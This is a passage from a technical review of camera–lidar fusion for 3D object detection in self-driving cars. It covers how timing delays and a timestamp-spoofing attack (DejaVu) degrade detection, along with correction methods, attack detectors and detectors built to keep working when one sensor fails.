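KITTI's 70% overlap rule leaves little room for a car that has moved since the scan. If the predicted box is perfect except that it sits a distance $d$ too far along the car's length $L$, the overlap is $(L-d)/(L+d)$. It stays at or above a threshold $\theta$ only if

$$d\le L\,\frac{1-\theta}{1+\theta}$$

For a car 3.9 m long and an overlap threshold of 0.7, the displacement limit is 0.69 m. KITTI's lidar makes about 10 scans a second, so a one-frame delay is 0.1 s. At a relative speed of 25 km/h, that delay is enough to turn a correct detection into a miss and a false alarm. The table gives the limits for typical KITTI objects.

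| | Size in the direction of the shift | Overlap needed | Largest shift | Relative speed over 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, shifted lengthwise | 3.9 m | 70% | 0.69 m | 25 km/h |
| Car, shifted sideways | 1.6 m | 70% | 0.28 m | 10 km/h |
| Cyclist, shifted lengthwise | 1.76 m | 50% | 0.59 m | 21 km/h |
| Pedestrian | 0.8 m | 50% | 0.27 m | 10 km/h |

Relative motion includes the vehicle's own motion. When the vehicle drives past a row of parked cars at 30 km/h, software that does not correct for this motion fails to match any of them. Only cars moving at about the same speed and in the same direction as the vehicle keep enough overlap. When the vehicle turns at 8° per second, a car 20 m ahead also appears to shift sideways by 0.28 m in one frame.

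This explanation depends on the overlap threshold and on whether Shahriar and colleagues corrected for the vehicle's motion, and they state neither. The 70% threshold fits the result for cars. With a 50% threshold, a car could shift by up to 1.3 m and still count as detected. A shift that large takes a relative speed of 47 km/h, so it is hard to see how the score would fall by 88% in ordinary streets.

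Pedestrians have the smallest margin, yet their score fell less than the score for cars, perhaps because KITTI's recording car was often stationary or moving slowly when it passed groups of pedestrians. The clean scores are surprisingly high, averaging 81.6 over the three classes, whereas Kårefjärds and colleagues measured 62.9 for MVX-Net on KITTI. Shahriar and colleagues may have used a looser threshold for the smaller classes, or their test recordings may overlap with the detector's training data.

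One late frame on nuScenes is almost certainly a delay of 0.5 s, five times as long as on KITTI. The term is ambiguous because the lidar scans 20 times a second but the annotators labelled only two moments a second, so a frame could last 0.05 s or 0.5 s. The longer delay fits the scores better. nuScenes matches predicted boxes to labelled ones by the distance between their centres. If every predicted car were within 2 m of its true position, all of them would still match at two of the four distance limits, and the score would stay at about 44 or higher. With both sensors late, the score fell to 9.6, so many cars must have been more than 2 m out of place. An error that large would take a relative speed of 144 km/h in 0.05 s, but only 14 km/h in 0.5 s.

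Shahriar and colleagues probably did not correct for the vehicle's motion on nuScenes either. Wang and colleagues found that with lidar data 0.5 s old, CMT kept 35% of its mAP without the correction and 77% with it. BEVFusion-MIT kept 34% of its score on cars.

DejaVu leaves out the correction, which makes sense for testing an attack because a false timestamp would spoil the correction too. But when a frame is late by accident and its timestamp is correct, the software can make the correction, so DejaVu's figures probably overstate the harm in that case.

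### What the attacker needs, and a simulated collision

DejaVu requires access to the vehicle's internal network, which Shahriar and colleagues assume an attacker gains through a physical connection, a remote software vulnerability or a compromised supplier. The attacker then interferes with the shared clock, a sensor's computer or the messages between programs, changing only the timing of the data. The images and scans are genuine recordings from the same vehicle, so a check for implausible sensor data may find nothing wrong. On a rig of small computers connected by automotive Ethernet, the pairing software accepted images and scans with matching timestamps although they were captured at clearly different moments.

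The team also attacked Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, in a simulated district of Tokyo. With old lidar data, the vehicle missed an oncoming truck at an intersection and hit it head-on. In another scene, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. Old scans also disturbed the vehicle's estimate of its own position, and it ran into a kerb. Shahriar and colleagues describe individual scenes and give no collision rate. More importantly, Autoware detected objects mainly with a lidar network in these simulations and used its only camera for traffic lights, so the head-on crash is evidence that old lidar data are dangerous but doesn't test camera–lidar fusion.

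Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried the attack on a real vehicle, where irregular network delays would make the timing harder to control. An attacker would need detailed knowledge of the sensors and the network. Their recordings also have low frame rates. At 20 scans a second instead of 10, one late frame would push a car below the overlap threshold only at relative speeds above about 50 km/h.

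### Compensating for a known delay

Wang and colleagues tested detectors on nuScenes with one sensor's data up to 0.5 s old but correctly timestamped. The table gives the mAP of CMT.

| | All data on time | Lidar 0.25 s late | Lidar 0.5 s late | Cameras 0.5 s late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.3 | 35.9 | 24.8 | 61.2 |
| Corrected for the vehicle's own motion | 70.3 | 60.6 | 54.1 | 63.5 |
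| With the AsyncBEV module | 69.8 | 68.3 | 66.4 | 69.1 |
| Late sensor switched off | – | 38.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |

Correcting for the vehicle's own motion is simple geometry and recovers most of the loss. With lidar data 0.5 s old, CMT with this correction scores 58.6 on stationary objects, compared with 61.0 when all data is on time. On moving objects, it falls from 36.8 to 11.9, below the 14.7 that CMT scores without lidar. Using a half-second-old scan is therefore better overall than using cameras alone, but worse for moving objects. With a scan 0.25 s old, CMT scores 21.1 on moving objects, which is also better than with cameras alone.

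AsyncBEV adds a small network that estimates how far moving objects have travelled. It takes a top-down map from each sensor, one current and one late, and predicts a velocity $v$ for every grid square. It then shifts the late features by

$$\Delta x = v\,\Delta t$$

where $\Delta t$ is the delay according to the timestamps. Without a delay the shift is zero, so the module leaves synchronised data alone. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that predicts the shift directly, and it scored lower both with and without a delay. CMT itself has no top-down camera map, so the module builds a simple one for this purpose. It adds about 300,000 parameters, and the detector slows from 6.7 to 6.3 frames a second.

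Comparing the two sensors' maps seems to matter less than one might expect. In UniBEV, the other detector tested, a version of the module that used only the late sensor's features came within 0.3 NDS points of the full version. Most of the speed information may come from the stacked lidar scans, in which a moving object leaves a trail.

In 2025, Meng Fan and colleagues proposed attaching to each lidar point its age relative to the moment of detection and letting the network learn how to use it. This gave CMT 61.3 mAP with a 0.5 s delay. StreamingFlow processes a whole sequence of past frames to predict the features at the required moment. Built into UniBEV, it scored 47.4 with the same delay and ran at 1.0 frame a second, compared with 57.1 and 2.7 frames a second for AsyncBEV. Vehicles that share sensor data by radio also face delays, which *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous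 Collaborative Perception* (2026) addresses by predicting how the features changed in the meantime.

AsyncBEV depends on a correct $\Delta t$. A DejaVu attack can make the delay look close to zero in the timestamps, and the module would then shift almost nothing. Fan and colleagues' method would have the same problem, because the ages attached to the points would be wrong.

A simpler approach doesn't use the timestamps. Wang and colleagues continued training CMT on lidar data with random delays of up to 0.5 s, without giving the network the delay. Its score with lidar data 0.5 s old rose from 24.8 to 63.0, while its score on synchronised data fell from 70.3 to 68.4. This should also help against false timestamps, although they did not test it against an attack. It worked less well for UniBEV, which lost 8.4 points on synchronised data. It is also unlikely to help when both sensors are late,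 because the detector then has no current data to correct the old data.

### Detecting false timestamps

To help prevent the attack, Shahriar and colleagues recommend using several independent time sources and cryptographically signed timestamps from hardware clocks. They also built a detector that compares the sensor data themselves. It converts images and scans into a common representation in which matching pairs are similar, then compares each of three consecutive images with each of three consecutive scans. A classifier trained only on normal driving flags unusual patterns among the nine similarities.

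Shahriar and colleagues rate the detector by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked sample gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For constant delays, the AUC was 0.97 on KITTI and 0.99 on nuScenes. For random delays, which are harder to detect because some pairs still match by chance, it was 0.92 and 0.88. The normal driving data used for training came from the same datasets as the test data, and Shahriar and colleagues warn that such detectors may not work as well in new driving conditions.

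A later detector, AION, looks for the best alignment between the two sequences over time instead of comparing fixed positions. Shahriar, in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, reports an average AUC of 0.95 when either the cameras or the lidar are under attack and 0.92 for most joint attacks, with few false alarms. On the road, the false-alarm rate would have to be very low, because a vehicle checking 10 pairs a second checks 36,000 an hour, and a rate of one in a thousand would mean 36 false alarms an hour. The software could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but the vehicle would then drive for longer on old data during a real attack.

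## CMT, MetaBEV and UniBEV: detectors built to run on one sensor

When a vehicle finds that one sensor's data are too old or damaged to use, it can switch that sensor off, provided the detector still works with the other. BEVFusion-MIT and TransFusion do not work without lidar. Several later detectors can run on both sensors, lidar alone or cameras alone with a single set of trained weights. Their designers changed both the network and the training, and experiments that separate the two changes suggest that the training matters more.

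### Why an empty map upsets the next layer

The convolutional layers that fuse the two maps in BEVFusion-MIT need a fixed number of input channels, so when the lidar is missing, the software fills the lidar channels with zeros. At each grid square, the first convolution computes a weighted sum

$$F = W_C F_C + W_L F_L + b$$

where $F_C$ and $F_L$ are the camera and lidar features around that square, and $W_C$, $W_L$ and $b$ are numbers fixed during training. Zeros in place of $F_L$ remove the second term, and the later layers then receive values unlike those they received in training.

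Suppose the fused value in one channel is 0.3 times the camera feature plus 0.7 times the lidar feature, and both features equal 2 where there is a car. Suppose also that the next layer subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0, a typical operation in these networks.

| | Fused value | Output of the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors working | 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Lidar lost, weights unchanged | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0 |
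| Cameras lost, weights unchanged | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Lidar lost, weights renormalised | 1.0 × 2 = 2.0 | 1.0 |

If the weights stay unchanged, losing the lidar leaves only 0.3 of the camera feature, and the next layer no longer detects the car. Losing the cameras does less damage because 0.7 of the signal remains. Renormalising divides the remaining weights by their sum. With only the camera left, that gives 0.3 / 0.3 = 1.0, which restores the signal to full strength.

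Renormalising restores only the size of the signal. If the camera feature is wrong, or represents a car differently from the lidar feature, the next layer receives a misleading value at full strength. Renormalising also works only if the software has marked the lidar as missing. If the software passes on a map of zeros as if it were data, the weights stay at 0.3 and 0.7 and the signal shrinks as before.

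### BEVFusion-PKU's independent streams

Liang and colleagues gave BEVFusion-PKU a camera stream that needs no lidar data. The lidar stream can be any network that produces a top-down map, and they tried three. They trained each stream separately, then trained the whole detector for nine more epochs (passes through the training data).

To fuse the maps, the detector stacks them, reduces the stack with a convolution, and multiplies each resulting channel by a factor between 0 and 1. It calculates these factors from the average of each channel over the whole map. The factors depend on the data, but they cannot simply reduce the lidar's contribution when the lidar fails, because the convolution has already mixed the two maps.

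With the best of its three lidar streams, BEVFusion-PKU scores 67.9 mAP on nuScenes using both sensors, compared with 64.9 for the lidar stream alone and 22.7 for the camera stream alone. *LiteFusion* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the detector scores 14.2 without lidar, 8.5 points below its own camera stream. The version that Zhang and colleagues retrained in 2026 scored practically zero without lidar. In either case, the camera stream still produces its map, and the accuracy is lost in the shared layers that follow, which learned from maps built with both sensors.

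### CMT's tokens with 3D positions

*Cross Modal Transformer* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents CMT, a detector that keeps image and lidar features in one list of tokens instead of building a joint map. Each token is a feature vector that describes a small part of an image or one square of the lidar map. CMT adds 3D position information to each token so that the network can relate image tokens to lidar tokens.

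An image token has a direction but no known distance. CMT therefore takes points at a series of depths $d_k$ along the token's line of sight and calculates where each lies in the lidar's coordinate frame:

$$p_k = T\,K^{-1}\,(u\,d_k,\; v\,d_k,\; d_k,\; 1)^{\top}$$

Here $(u,v)$ is the token's position in the image, $K$ contains the lens parameters, and $T$ is the extrinsic calibration from camera to lidar. A small network turns the coordinates of all these points into one vector, which CMT adds to the image feature. CMT gives each lidar token a similar vector based on the position of its grid square.

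CMT's object queries start from reference points spread through the space around the vehicle, so they exist whichever sensor fails, unlike TransFusion's. Six transformer layers update each query with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on how well the query matches each token in position and content, and they always add up to 1.

As a result, CMT's attention weights renormalise automatically when a sensor's tokens are removed. If a query gives the image tokens 0.3 of its weight and the lidar tokens 0.7, removing the lidar tokens raises the image tokens' share to 1.0. The sensors also have separate encoders. With ordinary training, CMT still does not cope with a lost lidar, although both properties should help.

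| mAP on nuScenes | Both sensors | Without cameras | Without lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMT, ordinary training | 69.1 | 48.7 | 0.0 |
| CMT, masked-modal training | 70.3 | 61.7 | 38.3 |
| CMT built and trained for one sensor | – | 62.4 | 40.6 |

Yan and colleagues call their version of modality dropout masked-modal training. A quarter of the training examples contain only images, a quarter contain only lidar data, and half contain both. The network is the same in the first two rows, so the whole gain of 38.3 points without lidar comes from the training.

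A plausible explanation is that lidar makes it easy to locate objects, so a network that always has lidar in training learns little about judging distance from images. Its image features only add what the lidar lacks, and without lidar the network cannot locate objects. Losing the cameras does less harm because the lidar features already contain the geometry. CMT kept 70% of its score without cameras, even after ordinary training.

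*Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble* (2024), which presents a detector derived from CMT, argues that CMT loses much of its accuracy without lidar because it cannot extract geometric information from the cameras. This is a fair description of CMT after ordinary training. After masked-modal training, CMT's accuracy still drops from 70.3 to 38.3 when lidar is missing, but that is only 2.3 points below the version trained on cameras alone, so most of the drop is due to how much less cameras can measure than lidar.

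Yan and colleagues also removed one camera at a time. This lowered CMT's NDS by 0.7 points on average, and by 1.1 points when the front camera was missing.

### MetaBEV's queries over whichever map exists

*MetaBEV* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2023) keeps the top-down maps but changes how the detector combines them. It reuses the camera and lidar encoders of BEVFusion-MIT and adds a third map, the meta-BEV, made up of one learned query per grid square. Each query predicts a few nearby positions in each sensor map, reads the features there, and adds them up with learned weights.

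Each sensor has its own small network, which chooses the positions a query reads in that sensor's map and the weight given to each. If the lidar map is missing, the lidar network goes unused and the query reads only the camera map. The detector repeats this over several layers, and other layers let the queries exchange information. Ge and colleagues argue that ordinary convolutions cannot handle an absent input because they apply the same weights everywhere, whatever data have arrived.

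Ge and colleagues' published equation for MetaBEV sums over sensors without explicitly correcting for how many are present, so a query may receive a smaller total when one is missing. To deal with this, MetaBEV relies on switched-modality training, in which the network receives camera data, lidar data or both, with fixed probabilities.

MetaBEV scores 69.2 NDS without cameras and 42.6 without lidar. Ren and colleagues list its mAP as 68.0 with both sensors and 39.0 without lidar. Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt MetaBEV from its description for *UniBEV* because its code was not public, and their copy scored 62.5 mAP with both sensors and 25.9 without lidar. They trained all their detectors without the usual data augmentation, which lowers every score, and used a different image network. The copy's mAP was 5.5 points below the published figure with both sensors but 13.1 points below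 it without lidar, so the published camera-only performance may depend heavily on details outside the fusion design.

### UniBEV's matching encoders and normalised weights

Wang and colleagues, who developed UniBEV, suspected that the camera and lidar maps in earlier detectors differed too much for the later layers to work with either one alone. BEVFusion-PKU and MetaBEV make the camera map by predicting depth and projecting features outward, but make the lidar map directly from 3D points. UniBEV builds both maps the same way.

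UniBEV starts from a 200 by 200 grid of learned queries shared by both sensors. Each query represents one square on the ground, with several reference points above it at different heights. To build the camera map, UniBEV uses the calibration to project these points into every image where they are visible and collects nearby image features. To build the lidar map, it collects lidar features around the same locations. After three layers of this process, the two maps have the same size and number of channels.

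UniBEV then combines the maps with what Wang and colleagues call channel normalised weights. For each of the 256 channels $i$, training fixes one number per sensor, $A_C(i)$ and $A_L(i)$, and the camera's weight is

$$\bar A_C(i)=\frac{e^{A_C(i)}}{e^{A_C(i)}+e^{A_L(i)}}$$

The lidar's weight is 1 minus the camera's. If the lidar value is 0.85 higher than the camera value, the camera gets a weight of 0.3 and the lidar 0.7, as in the example above. If the lidar is missing, the denominator contains only the camera's term, so the camera's weight becomes 1. In the trained network, the weights average 0.41 for the camera and 0.59 for the lidar, but they vary a lot between channels.

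The weights are fixed after training, so although they account for a missing sensor, they do not adjust to fog or a noisy scan. Wang and colleagues suggest adapting them to conditions as future work. MoME, covered in the next section, goes further and chooses a sensor for each object.

UniBEV compares the normalised weights with two simpler methods. All three versions used modality dropout in training and had the same number of channels after fusion. Without lidar, stacking the maps and filling the gap with zeros scored 34.4 mAP, plain averaging 35.1 and normalised weights 35.0. Zero-filling does much less harm than the shrinking signal suggests, because a network that has often seen zeros in training learns to deal with them. Replacing the shared queries with separate ones for each sensor made even less difference, lowering the score without lidar from 35.0 to 34.9.

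The mix of training examples mattered far more. Wang and colleagues always gave the network data from both sensors in half of the examples and varied the input in the other half.

| Training examples with both sensors / lidar only / cameras only | Both sensors | Without cameras | Without lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 0% / 50% | 63.2 | 45.5 | 36.0 |
| 50% / 12.5% / 37.5% | 64.0 | 57.8 | 35.8 |
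| 50% / 25% / 25% (their standard) | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| 50% / 37.5% / 12.5% | 63.8 | 58.3 | 33.2 |
| 50% / 50% / 0% | 60.8 | 55.9 | 3.0 |

Even with its matching encoders and normalised weights, UniBEV scores only 3.0 without lidar if it was trained on no camera-only examples, compared with 33.2 if one training example in eight was camera-only. Without cameras, it reaches 45.5 even if it has never seen a lidar-only example. CMT has a quite different design but shows the same dependence on training and the same asymmetry between sensors. Wang and colleagues conclude that a fusion network relies mainly on its more informative sensor, so joint training teaches it to use the lidar features well, but it needs camera-only examples to learn to use the camera features.

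Architecture still matters when every detector is trained with dropout. In the same tests, UniBEV scores 35.0 without lidar, the MetaBEV copy 25.9, and BEVFusion-PKU 22.6. Wang and colleagues attribute this lead to better aligned maps. However, UniBEV's camera branch also scores higher when trained on images alone, at 36.9 against 28.1 for a camera-only detector that builds its map by depth prediction, as the MetaBEV copy and BEVFusion-PKU do. Much of UniBEV's lead therefore seems to come from a better camera detector, and a smaller part from better tolerance of missing lidar.

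### Do they match the surviving sensor?

The table compares the four designs with Yu and colleagues' single-sensor requirement. Scores are mAP, except for the figures without cameras in the published MetaBEV row, which are NDS. Baselines come from the same experiments wherever possible. The published MetaBEV is compared with BEVFusion-MIT's camera-only version, which has the same type of camera encoder, and with its own lidar-only version.

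| | Both sensors | Without lidar | Camera-only baseline | Without cameras | Lidar-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 40.6 | 61.7 | 62.4 |
| MetaBEV, as published | 68.0 | 39.0 | 35.6 | 69.2 (NDS) | 69.3 (NDS) |
| MetaBEV, rebuilt | 62.5 | 25.9 | 28.1 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 | 36.9 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| BEVFusion-PKU, retrained with dropout | 58.7 | 22.6 | 28.1 | 49.1 | 57.0 |

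Without cameras, UniBEV meets the requirement and the rebuilt MetaBEV equals its baseline. The published MetaBEV and CMT fall short by margins too small to matter much. Only BEVFusion-PKU falls well short, scoring 7.9 points below a lidar-only detector, even though it was also trained with dropout here.

Without lidar, only the published MetaBEV passes against its camera-only baseline, and that result is doubtful because the baseline is easy to beat. Ge and colleagues also list camera-only versions of MetaBEV at 49.4 and 55.5 mAP, at least 10 points above the fusion detector without lidar. Those scores look too high to serve as a baseline, since they are more than 7 points above any other camera-only detector in their comparison. UniBEV's result also depends on the baseline. It scores 1.9 points below its own camera branch but 5.9 points below BEVFormer-S, a stronger camera-only detector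 that Wang and colleagues trained in the same way.

When the lidar fails, a separate camera-only network would score about 2 points higher than CMT or UniBEV. A developer could store such a network and load it when needed, but Wang and colleagues see an advantage in a single set of weights, which can serve vehicles with different sensors and keeps working after a failure without loading anything. The 2-point loss seems acceptable, since losing the lidar already lowers the score by about 30 points. UniBEV also runs faster on one sensor, at 2.5 frames a second on cameras alone and 3.9 on lidar alone, compared with 1.6 on both. These speeds are for an older graphics processor and are too low for driving.

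### What dropout costs on clean data

One would expect modality dropout to hurt performance when both sensors work, because the network trains on fewer complete examples, but the results so far are mixed. The table compares training with and without dropout for CMT and for three retrainings of BEVFusion-MIT.

| mAP on nuScenes | Both sensors, ordinary training | Both sensors, with dropout | Without lidar, ordinary training | Without lidar, with dropout |
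|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 69.1 | 70.3 | 0.0 | 38.3 |
| BEVFusion-MIT, retrained in 2023 | 68.5 | 68 | 0.5 | 32 |
| BEVFusion-MIT, retrained in 2026 | 66.9 | 56.1 | 0.0 | 12.1 |
| BEVFusion-MIT, converted to SB-BEVFusion | 66.9 | 67.4 | 1.1 | 20.0 |

Yan and colleagues did the 2023 retraining and report rounded scores. The scores for ordinary training in that row are from the published detector, so part of the half-point difference may come from the training setup. Zhang and colleagues did the 2026 retraining, the only one with a large loss on clean data. Essl and colleagues made the last version, which also averages the two maps instead of stacking them, so its results reflect changes in both design and training.

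CMT gained 1.2 points on clean data when trained with dropout. Yan and colleagues claim only that dropout does no harm, which is safer to conclude from a single comparison. The gain could be real, because dropout can keep a network from relying too much on one kind of feature. UniBEV's results offer some support. It scored 58.3 on lidar-only detection when its training included some camera-only examples, and 55.9 when all the single-sensor examples contained lidar. The camera-only examples evidently helped the shared layers as well.

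Wang and colleagues did not train UniBEV without dropout, so any loss in accuracy from dropout on clean data is unknown. Their experiments do show that the score depends on which sensors are dropped in training. With both sensors working, it falls from 64.2 to 60.8 when only the cameras are dropped in training, and to 63.2 when only the lidar is.

It is unclear why Zhang and colleagues lost 10.8 points on clean data with a detector that Yan and colleagues retrained with almost no loss. The length of training, its starting point and the share of dropped examples could all contribute. A loss of that size is therefore a result of one training setup, and a developer who sees one should probably change the setup before giving up on dropout. The gap without lidar is even larger, 12.1 against 32, and supports the same conclusion.

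### Newer designs: LiteFusion, CrossRay3D and SB-BEVFusion

LiteFusion relies mainly on cameras, whereas fusion detectors usually depend on lidar. Ren and colleagues start from BEVFormer, a camera-only detector that also uses past frames, and add lidar data as extra geometry. They convert the lidar points into a depth image for the image network and a top-down grid for the layers that build the bird's-eye-view map. Small modules mix this information into the camera features at each stage. LiteFusion has no separate lidar network, partly because such networks usually need a special type of 3D convolution that runs well mainly on Nvidia processors. The additions increase the number of parameters by only 1.1%.

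The image network mixes the features using quaternions, which are numbers with four components. Ren and colleagues put the image features in one component and the lidar depth features in another. The rules for multiplying quaternions fix how the components interact, so the layer needs fewer parameters than an ordinary one. In their smaller model, this method scored 58.3 mAP, compared with 55.7 for stacking the features and 56.9 for an ordinary network layer.

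Built on the larger version of BEVFormer, LiteFusion raises mAP from 41.9 to 62.3. Without lidar it scores 36.1, 5.8 points below the original camera detector, so training with lidar apparently made it worse at detecting objects from cameras alone. Ren and colleagues write that LiteFusion needs no additional training scheme, which suggests that they did not use modality dropout. If so, architecture alone lets a camera-first design score far above the 0.0 that CMT gets without lidar after ordinary training. Some dropout might recover the 5.8 points.

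The 39.2 mAP without lidar that Ren and colleagues highlight comes from a larger model with a stronger image network, which scores 67.8 with lidar. They call this the best robustness in their comparison, but it is 0.2 points above the published MetaBEV result, and they give no camera-only score for the same image network. They did not test LiteFusion without cameras, but it would presumably do badly, since it uses lidar only to modify camera features.

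*CrossRay3D* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, is strongest without cameras. Like CMT, it uses tokens with 3D positions, but it keeps only those likely to show an object. To train this selection, Yang, Liu and colleagues draw a ray from the camera through each image token and label the token as useful if the ray hits a real object's box. For lidar tokens the ray runs straight up from the grid square. With its default settings, CrossRay3D runs at 7.0 frames a second, compared with 3.8 for CMT on the same graphics processor.

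Yang and colleagues write that CrossRay3D reaches 70.6 mAP without cameras, but their results table lists 70.6 as the NDS and 66.5 as the mAP. That mAP is only 3.5 points below the 70.0 the detector scores with both sensors. Without lidar, it scores 34.0.

CrossRay3D reports single-sensor scores only for the nuScenes test set, 66.7 for lidar and 44.9 for cameras, but runs its failure tests on the validation set. The fusion detector scores 1.8 points higher on the test set than on the validation set, so subtracting 1.8 from the single-sensor scores gives rough baselines of 65 and 43. By this estimate, CrossRay3D reaches the lidar baseline without cameras but falls about 9 points short of the camera baseline without lidar. When lidar covers only the front 180°, it scores 54.9, a little more than halfway between its scores with no lidar and with full lidar, so it seems to make good use of the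 remaining half. TransFusion scores 31.1 in the same test.

SB-BEVFusion averages the camera and lidar maps when both exist and passes a single map on unchanged. This is the renormalising rule with both weights fixed at 0.5. Every training example appears three times, once with both sensors and once with each sensor alone.

Essl and colleagues also tried letting the lidar features attend to the camera features, and fading out one sensor during training. Under corruption, both methods kept a smaller share of their clean score than averaging did.

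Without cameras, SB-BEVFusion scores 64.5 mAP and 69.6 NDS, practically equal to the 64.7 and 69.3 that Ge and colleagues list for the lidar-only version of BEVFusion-MIT. Without lidar, it scores 20.0 mAP, 15.6 points below the camera-only version's 35.6, even though it uses both dropout and renormalisation.

The most likely reason is the short training, which lasted three epochs with the camera and lidar encoders frozen. If the depth estimator relies on measured lidar distances, as Song and colleagues describe, it cannot learn to work without them while frozen, and the layers after it cannot correct a map with features at the wrong depth. Yan and colleagues' score of 32 for BEVFusion-MIT with dropout fits this explanation if they also trained the camera encoder. UniBEV, which Essl and colleagues include in their comparison, scores 35.0 without lidar but only 58.2 without cameras, 6.3 points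 less than SB-BEVFusion.

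## MoME and SARFusion: choosing a sensor for each object

Switching off a whole sensor makes sense when a fault affects all of its data, but many faults affect only part of the scene. Mud on one of six cameras leaves five clean images, and a lidar with a blocked window can lose one side of the street while still measuring the other normally. A detector that ignores the lidar then discards good measurements, while one that keeps fusing as usual combines images with blank lidar data wherever the scan is missing.

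*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents MoME, a detector that chooses the sensors separately for each candidate object. With lidar points only within 60° either side of straight ahead, MoME scored 50.6 mAP on nuScenes. When the part of the network that makes the choice could read the whole scene instead of the area around each object, the score fell to 25.7. That version scored 42.3 with no lidar at all, so it did worse with a third of the scan than with none.

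Computing fusion weights for each object can also help when both sensors work. On clean data, Deng and colleagues' PoIFusion reached 71.2 mAP with weights computed for each object and 69.3 with weights fixed in training.

### Three decoders and a router

MoME uses the same kinds of image and lidar networks as CMT and also represents candidate objects as queries. It has three transformer decoders that can each turn a query into a box. The lidar decoder uses only lidar features, the camera decoder uses only image features, and the fused decoder uses both. The decoders share the same weights across their six layers and differ only in their input features.

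A router, consisting of a single attention layer, picks the decoder for each query. Every query has a reference point in 3D space, which the software projects onto the top-down lidar map and, using the stored calibration, into one camera image. The router reads only a small window around each projected point. In the lidar map the window is 5 by 5 squares, or 3 m by 3 m. In the image it is 15 by 15 feature cells, or about 240 by 240 pixels. The router then outputs three probabilities for query $i$,

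$$\mathbf{p}_i=[\,p_{i,L},\;p_{i,C},\;p_{i,LC}\,]$$

for the lidar, camera and fused decoders, and the query goes to the decoder with the highest.

Park and colleagues first train the three decoders for 20 epochs on complete data. Every query passes through all three, and the loss is the sum of their detection errors. They then freeze the decoders and train the router for two more epochs, removing the lidar in a third of the examples and the cameras in another third. The router's target for every query in a frame is the camera decoder when the lidar is missing, the lidar decoder when the cameras are missing, and the fused decoder otherwise.

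The router therefore never trains on frames where different queries need different sensors. It can still handle them, because a window inside a lost lidar sector looks much like any window in a frame without lidar.

### One car in a lost lidar sector

Suppose the lidar has lost everything except the 120° ahead, and a car is 20 m to the left of the vehicle. The lidar network still produces a map of the whole area, but the squares around the car are blank. The left camera shows the car normally. MoME's queries do not come from lidar detections, so one of them can still have its reference point near the car.

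In the image, a 4.5 m car at this distance is about 285 pixels long, and the router's image window covers most of it. The lidar window covers 25 blank squares. In training, blank lidar squares were always paired with the camera decoder, so the router might output 0.02 for lidar, 0.90 for cameras and 0.08 for fusion (invented figures), which would send the query to the camera decoder.

There the query reads image features from all six cameras, not just the features inside the window. Six layers update the query in turn, and a final network converts it into a class, position, size, heading and speed. The estimated distance to the object is likely to be less accurate than with lidar, but a box 1.5 m off still counts as a match at two of the four nuScenes distance thresholds.

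A query for a car straight ahead has lidar points in its window, so it goes to the fused decoder, which detects the car with the usual accuracy. Without routing, the query for the car on the left would also have gone to the fused decoder. Park and colleagues trained that decoder only on complete data, so it would probably have missed the car, as TransFusion and both BEVFusion detectors usually do. Those three detectors score between 20 and 22 in this test, not far below the 25.7 of the router that reads the whole scene.

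In the test, about two thirds of the surroundings had no lidar data. The router sent 62% of the queries to the camera decoder and 38% to the fused one, so it identified the missing sector fairly well.

### Where the routing helps

Park and colleagues narrowed the lidar's field of view in steps and compared MoME with CMT. The table gives mAP, and the angles are measured to either side of straight ahead.

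| Lidar coverage | 180° (all) | 150° | 120° | 90° | 60° | 30° | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 70.3 | 65.4 | 53.8 | 49.0 | 43.9 | 35.0 | 38.3 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 54.2 | 50.6 | 44.0 | 42.5 |

With the narrowest sector, CMT does worse than with no lidar, while MoME still gains slightly from the remaining points. If objects are spread evenly around the vehicle, a rough target for the 60° setting is a third of the clean score plus two thirds of the score without lidar. This gives 52.1 for MoME, which reaches 50.6, and 49.0 for CMT, which reaches 43.9. Thai and colleagues' rerun of MoME scored 48.2, also well above CMT's published score.

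For most other partial faults, MoME's lead over CMT is smaller than its 0.9-point lead on clean data.

| mAP | CMT | MoME |
|---|---|---|
| One camera missing | 68.1 | 68.6 |
| Mud on the images | 65.0 | 65.6 |
| Lidar points deleted from half of the objects | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| 4 lidar beams left out of 32 | 54.9 | 55.0 |

Routing hardly matters in these cases because fusion is usually still the best option. With mud on the images, MoME scores 65.6, two points more than with no cameras, so the dirty images still help, and sending queries to the lidar decoder would have gained little.

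The router also doesn't explain MoME's good results when a whole sensor is missing. MEFormer, the detector in *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble*, has no router, but like MoME it trains one set of decoder weights on lidar, on images and on both. It gets the same scores as MoME, 42.5 without lidar and 63.6 without cameras. Both detectors beat the camera-only and lidar-only versions of CMT, which score 40.6 and 62.4, while CMT itself does not. Training each decoding path on every example seems to work better than CMT's modality dropout.

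MEFormer combines the three results instead of choosing between them. A last attention layer updates each fused candidate with nearby candidates from the lidar and camera paths. It adds a bias

$$M_{ij}=\alpha\,\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert+\beta$$

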